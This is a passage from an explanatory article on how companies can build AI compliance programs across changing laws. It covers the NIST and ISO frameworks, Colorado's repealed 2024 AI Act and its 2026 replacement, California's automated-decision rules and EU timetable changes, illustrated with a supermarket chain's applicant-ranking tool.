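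Goodwin expects developers to respond by defining the intended uses of their tools more clearly in contracts. This is a lawful way to limit their liability, since these provisions don't make them liable for uses they didn't intend. A company buying a hiring tool should therefore check that the contract covers what it plans to do with the tool. If a retail chain's contract covers only ranking applicants for store jobs and the chain also ranks candidates for management, the chain alone may be liable for the management decisions.

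## How can one program cope with laws that differ and keep changing?

A company that writes its policies and contracts around one AI law has to rewrite them when the law changes. Yavorsky advises building on what the laws have in common. On the DataGrail panel in October 2025, she said her team helps companies see the "through lines" in European and US legislation, as it did with privacy laws. She named the OECD AI Principles, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as sources for this common core. The aim is a program resilient to the laws arriving over the next 18 to 24 months, which end between April and October 2027.

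A company could instead pick the strictest law and follow it everywhere. That worked fairly well for privacy, because many countries copied the GDPR. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna told the panel that countries aren't copying the EU AI Act in the same way, mainly because it is too complex and bureaucratic. South Korea and Japan have passed much lighter laws. Countries seem more willing to adopt general principles. Israel has no AI act, for example, but its non-binding national policy follows the OECD principles, according to Orrick's summary of its own October 2025 panel.

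### What the three frameworks ask of a company

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), be transparent and explainable, be robust, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. They don't specify which documents a company should write or which tests it should run.

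NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and accountability across the company.
- **Map** means establishing what a system is for, who uses it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure** means testing and tracking the risks, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to tackle first, acting on them and monitoring the system in use.

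The supermarket chain would name someone to answer for its ranking tool, record that the tool affects job applicants, and compare its scores for men and women with similar experience. If the scores differed without good reason, the chain would fix the tool, limit its use or drop it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A company has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and justify its choice of controls. It then has to audit this management system internally and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard, whereas NIST offers no certification for its framework. A certificate shows only that the company manages AI in an orderly way, so the ranking tool could still treat women unfairly.

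Yavorsky didn't match the frameworks to her own steps on the panel, but they fit fairly closely:

| Yavorsky's step | NIST function | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI in use and its purposes | Map | Scope of the management system and records of its resources |
| Decide what triggers an assessment, then assess the risks | Map and measure | Risk assessment and assessment of effects on people |
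| Build in mitigation | Manage | Risk treatment plan and controls |
| Set roles, staff rules and vendor terms | Govern | AI policy, responsibilities and supplier controls |

Yavorsky's steps give the least detail on measurement. She didn't explain how to test a tool for bias or inaccuracy, or what error rate to accept. NIST and ISO don't set an acceptable error rate either, so the company has to choose one.

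### Five bodies of US law

Yavorsky divides the US law on AI into five bodies:

1. Existing federal law that continues to apply, such as intellectual property and consumer protection law. She included tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, although most tort law comes from the states.
2. Privacy laws with rules on automated decisions.
3. State laws on AI.
4. Guidance from federal agencies on how their existing rules apply to AI. Her examples were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.
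5. Litigation and investigations, which show how regulators and courts apply the law. One of her examples was algorithmic disgorgement, in which the Federal Trade Commission makes a company delete algorithms it built with improperly obtained data.

The ranking tool could fall under all five. Federal law already prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, for instance, and California has privacy rules on automated hiring decisions. Some of these bodies of law are more stable than others. An agency can withdraw guidance without a vote in Congress, while the federal ban on employment discrimination dates from 1964. A company that wants its program to last should therefore cover the older laws first.

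State AI laws get the most attention, partly because the numbers sound alarming. Yavorsky told the panel that states had proposed over a thousand AI laws since the start of 2025, but that Orrick's tracker of laws in effect listed about 150. Orrick's summary of its own panel from the same period gave a figure of 160 or more. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives firmer totals. States introduced 1,208 bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or about one in eight, compared with 634 introduced and 99 enacted in 2024.

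The tracker listed more than 200 laws by the end of April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). It now seems to include laws that aren't yet in force, since the April additions include New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models and takes effect in January 2027. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, slightly behind the previous year's pace. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some laws twice.

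Most of these laws won't matter to any one company. The supermarket chain can ignore Idaho's new law on generative AI in education, but if it has stores in Maryland, it should read that state's new law on algorithmic pricing.

Omer Tene puts less weight on AI statutes. He told the panel that AI in the US is still governed mainly by laws that don't mention it, so he asks clients what they use AI for. If they use it to write code, he looks at copyright and at whether open-source code could contaminate their product. If they use it in HR, he asks whether it helps with performance reviews or with hiring and firing. If it handles personal information, he checks what their agreements with customers and vendors allow.

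This approach works well when laws change, because repealing an AI statute doesn't remove the copyright problem or the risk of a discrimination claim. But a company using it can miss duties that exist only in an AI statute, such as telling a rejected applicant that software was used in the decision. A company following Yavorsky's program needs her inventory to find its uses of AI and Tene's questions to find out which laws apply to each one.

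### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado is the best test of Yavorsky's answer so far, because the state passed and then repealed a law that rewarded companies for following the NIST framework. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to document a system's purpose, training data, limitations and testing for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete impact assessments. They also had to tell people about the system before a decision and, if the decision went against them, give reasons and a chance to appeal.

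The act used the NIST framework in two ways. Goodwin explains that a deployer could demonstrate reasonable care by maintaining a risk program consistent with the framework. The act also gave companies a defense if they both found and fixed a violation through testing, feedback or internal review, and otherwise complied with the framework or a recognized equivalent.

Yavorsky and three Orrick colleagues published advice on the act in June 2024 and updated it in September 2025. They recommended that companies develop a framework for managing AI risks, assess third-party AI, adapt contracting procedures, and keep records of how they built any AI of their own, how people should use it and what they did to reduce its risks. The article didn't mention the NIST defense, which was surely one of the better reasons to adopt NIST's framework.

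The article warned that the act might change before it took effect. By September 2025, legislators had already delayed it from 1 February to 30 June 2026, after a special session in which they couldn't agree on its substance. Yavorsky and her colleagues used a letter from the governor to suggest how the act might change. They correctly expected Colorado to drop the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. They also thought the final law might cover only systems with a real impact on important decisions, but the state partly did the opposite.

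### The law that replaced it

In March 2026, a working group convened by Polis proposed a new framework. The following month, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had brought against the 2024 Act. Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May, repealing the act before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027.

It regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. For the supermarket chain's ranking tool, the two laws compare as follows:

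| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 | What remains useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law covers the tool | The ranking is a substantial factor in a hiring decision | The ranking is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | An inventory entry on how managers use the ranking |
| Internal governance | Risk program and impact assessments | Neither, but three years of compliance records | Both, as voluntary evidence of care |
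| What the developer supplies | Detailed documents, including tests for discrimination | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limits, instructions and notice of changes | Questions for the vendor and a file of its answers |
| Notice before a decision | Use of the tool and information about the decision | Use of the tool and how to learn more; a prominent public notice can be enough | A shorter version of any draft notice |
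| After a rejection | Main reasons, the tool's role and its data; correction and appeal | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the tool's role; correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review | Decision records and staff who can review a case |

The new law requires less of each company but may cover more of them. Goodwin says "non-de minimis", the legal term for more than a minor factor, is probably a lower threshold than "substantial". The law also removes exemptions for banks and narrows those for healthcare organizations, so a bank that had reason to ignore the 2024 Act may now have to comply with the new law.

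The new law also drops the word "AI". The 2024 Act defined an AI system, much as the OECD does, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce scores, predictions or similar output. If the chain also scores applicants with a fixed formula that gives two points for each year of experience, an inventory limited to AI might leave the formula out, even though the new law could cover it.

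### Rules still in draft

Companies don't yet seem to have the final details of Colorado's law. The attorney general has to adopt rules before the law starts, and his office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. An interim draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October, but no final version appears to have come out by early December.

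In the August draft, Colorado asked the public to help choose between two tests for when the law regulates an AI tool. The law firm Fisher Phillips explained in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to narrow the October draft's presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision.

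The Chamber, a business lobby, also wanted at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are issued. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that the offer doesn't bind the office or define those terms. The complaint is fair, but the statute has been public since May, and a company can start on most of its duties without the rules.

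Enforcement may start late. The legal news site LawFuel reports that a stay in xAI's lawsuit also covers the new law. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI will file within 28 days of the final rules. LawFuel still advises companies to assume the January date will hold.

### Was the preparation wasted?

A company that had finished its impact assessments by spring 2026 had done work that Colorado law no longer requires. It also lost the defense for following the NIST framework. In its place, the new law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after a notice from the attorney general, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This chance to fix violations ends in 2030 and doesn't depend on following any framework.

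Under the new duties, the chain also has to tell applicants about the tool, explain rejections and let people correct their data. An excellent internal risk program won't help much if nobody can tell a rejected applicant how the ranking affected the decision. The OECD principles call for transparency, but they don't require a company to send a notice within 30 days.

Goodwin's lawyers, by contrast, expect companies to keep using governance frameworks after the repeal to demonstrate reasonable care, even though the law no longer explicitly imposes that duty. This is mainly because companies can't use contracts to shift their share of liability for discrimination. The chain would then want records showing that it tested the tool and used it as the developer intended. Goodwin adds that other laws, such as the Colorado Privacy Act, may still require a risk assessment.

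Goodwin is Tene's firm, so this isn't independent support for the DataGrail panel's advice, but other firms give similar advice. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* tells companies to inventory their automated decision tools, update their disclosures and review vendor contracts. Davis Polk suggests looking for ways to reuse existing AI compliance plans. All these firms earn money from compliance work, but the inventory is hard to avoid, since a company can't notify applicants about a tool it doesn't know it has.

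Goodwin's argument about reasonable care is limited because some discrimination claims depend on a hiring practice's effects rather than the employer's intentions. Careful records may not defeat those claims, and may be more useful for showing that the developer is mostly at fault.

The four preparations that Yavorsky and her colleagues recommended are still fairly useful because they were so general. Developers still need documentation, and deployers still need to understand the tools they buy. The companies that lost the most were probably those that had gone further and written assessments to the 2024 Act's exact specifications.

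### One hiring tool in two states

Companies that build their programs on common principles still have much to do to comply with each jurisdiction's laws. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's.

Suppose the chain's managers read the ranking, look at each application and make their own choice. California's rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, so they probably wouldn't cover this tool if the managers understand the ranking, have the authority to depart from it and review the other relevant information. Colorado's law could still apply, because it covers technology that only guides or assists a decision, as long as the output affects the outcome.

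If the managers simply accepted the top ten names, both states' rules could apply. California would then require the fuller notice beforehand, explaining how the tool works and, in many cases, how to opt out. Colorado would require most of its details after a rejection. So the chain can't treat either state's law as the strictest and follow it everywhere.

The chain can use one record of what the tool does, what data it uses and what the managers do with the result to write separate notices for California and Colorado. Yavorsky recommended this method on RegFi.

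### Moving dates in Europe and Washington

The EU has changed its timetable as well. Orrick's October 2025 summary said the rules for high-risk systems would fully apply in August 2027, which was the later of two dates in the act at the time. Rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. A company with a hiring tool could easily have taken the wrong date from the summary.

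In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package that simplifies EU digital law. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The chain would get 16 more months to prepare its ranking tool for Europe. Both dates fall after the 18 to 24 months Yavorsky had in mind, so the hardest European test of her advice won't come within that period.

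The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that lets the attorney general sue states over AI rules the attorney general considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules.

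ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have kept legislating in the meantime. Colorado repealed its law partly in response to federal pressure, but replaced it with another one. Snell & Wilmer notes that xAI's constitutional challenge remains pending and that many of its arguments may also apply to the new law. If the challenge succeeds, the chain may no longer have to send Colorado's notices, but it will still have to avoid discriminating against job applicants.
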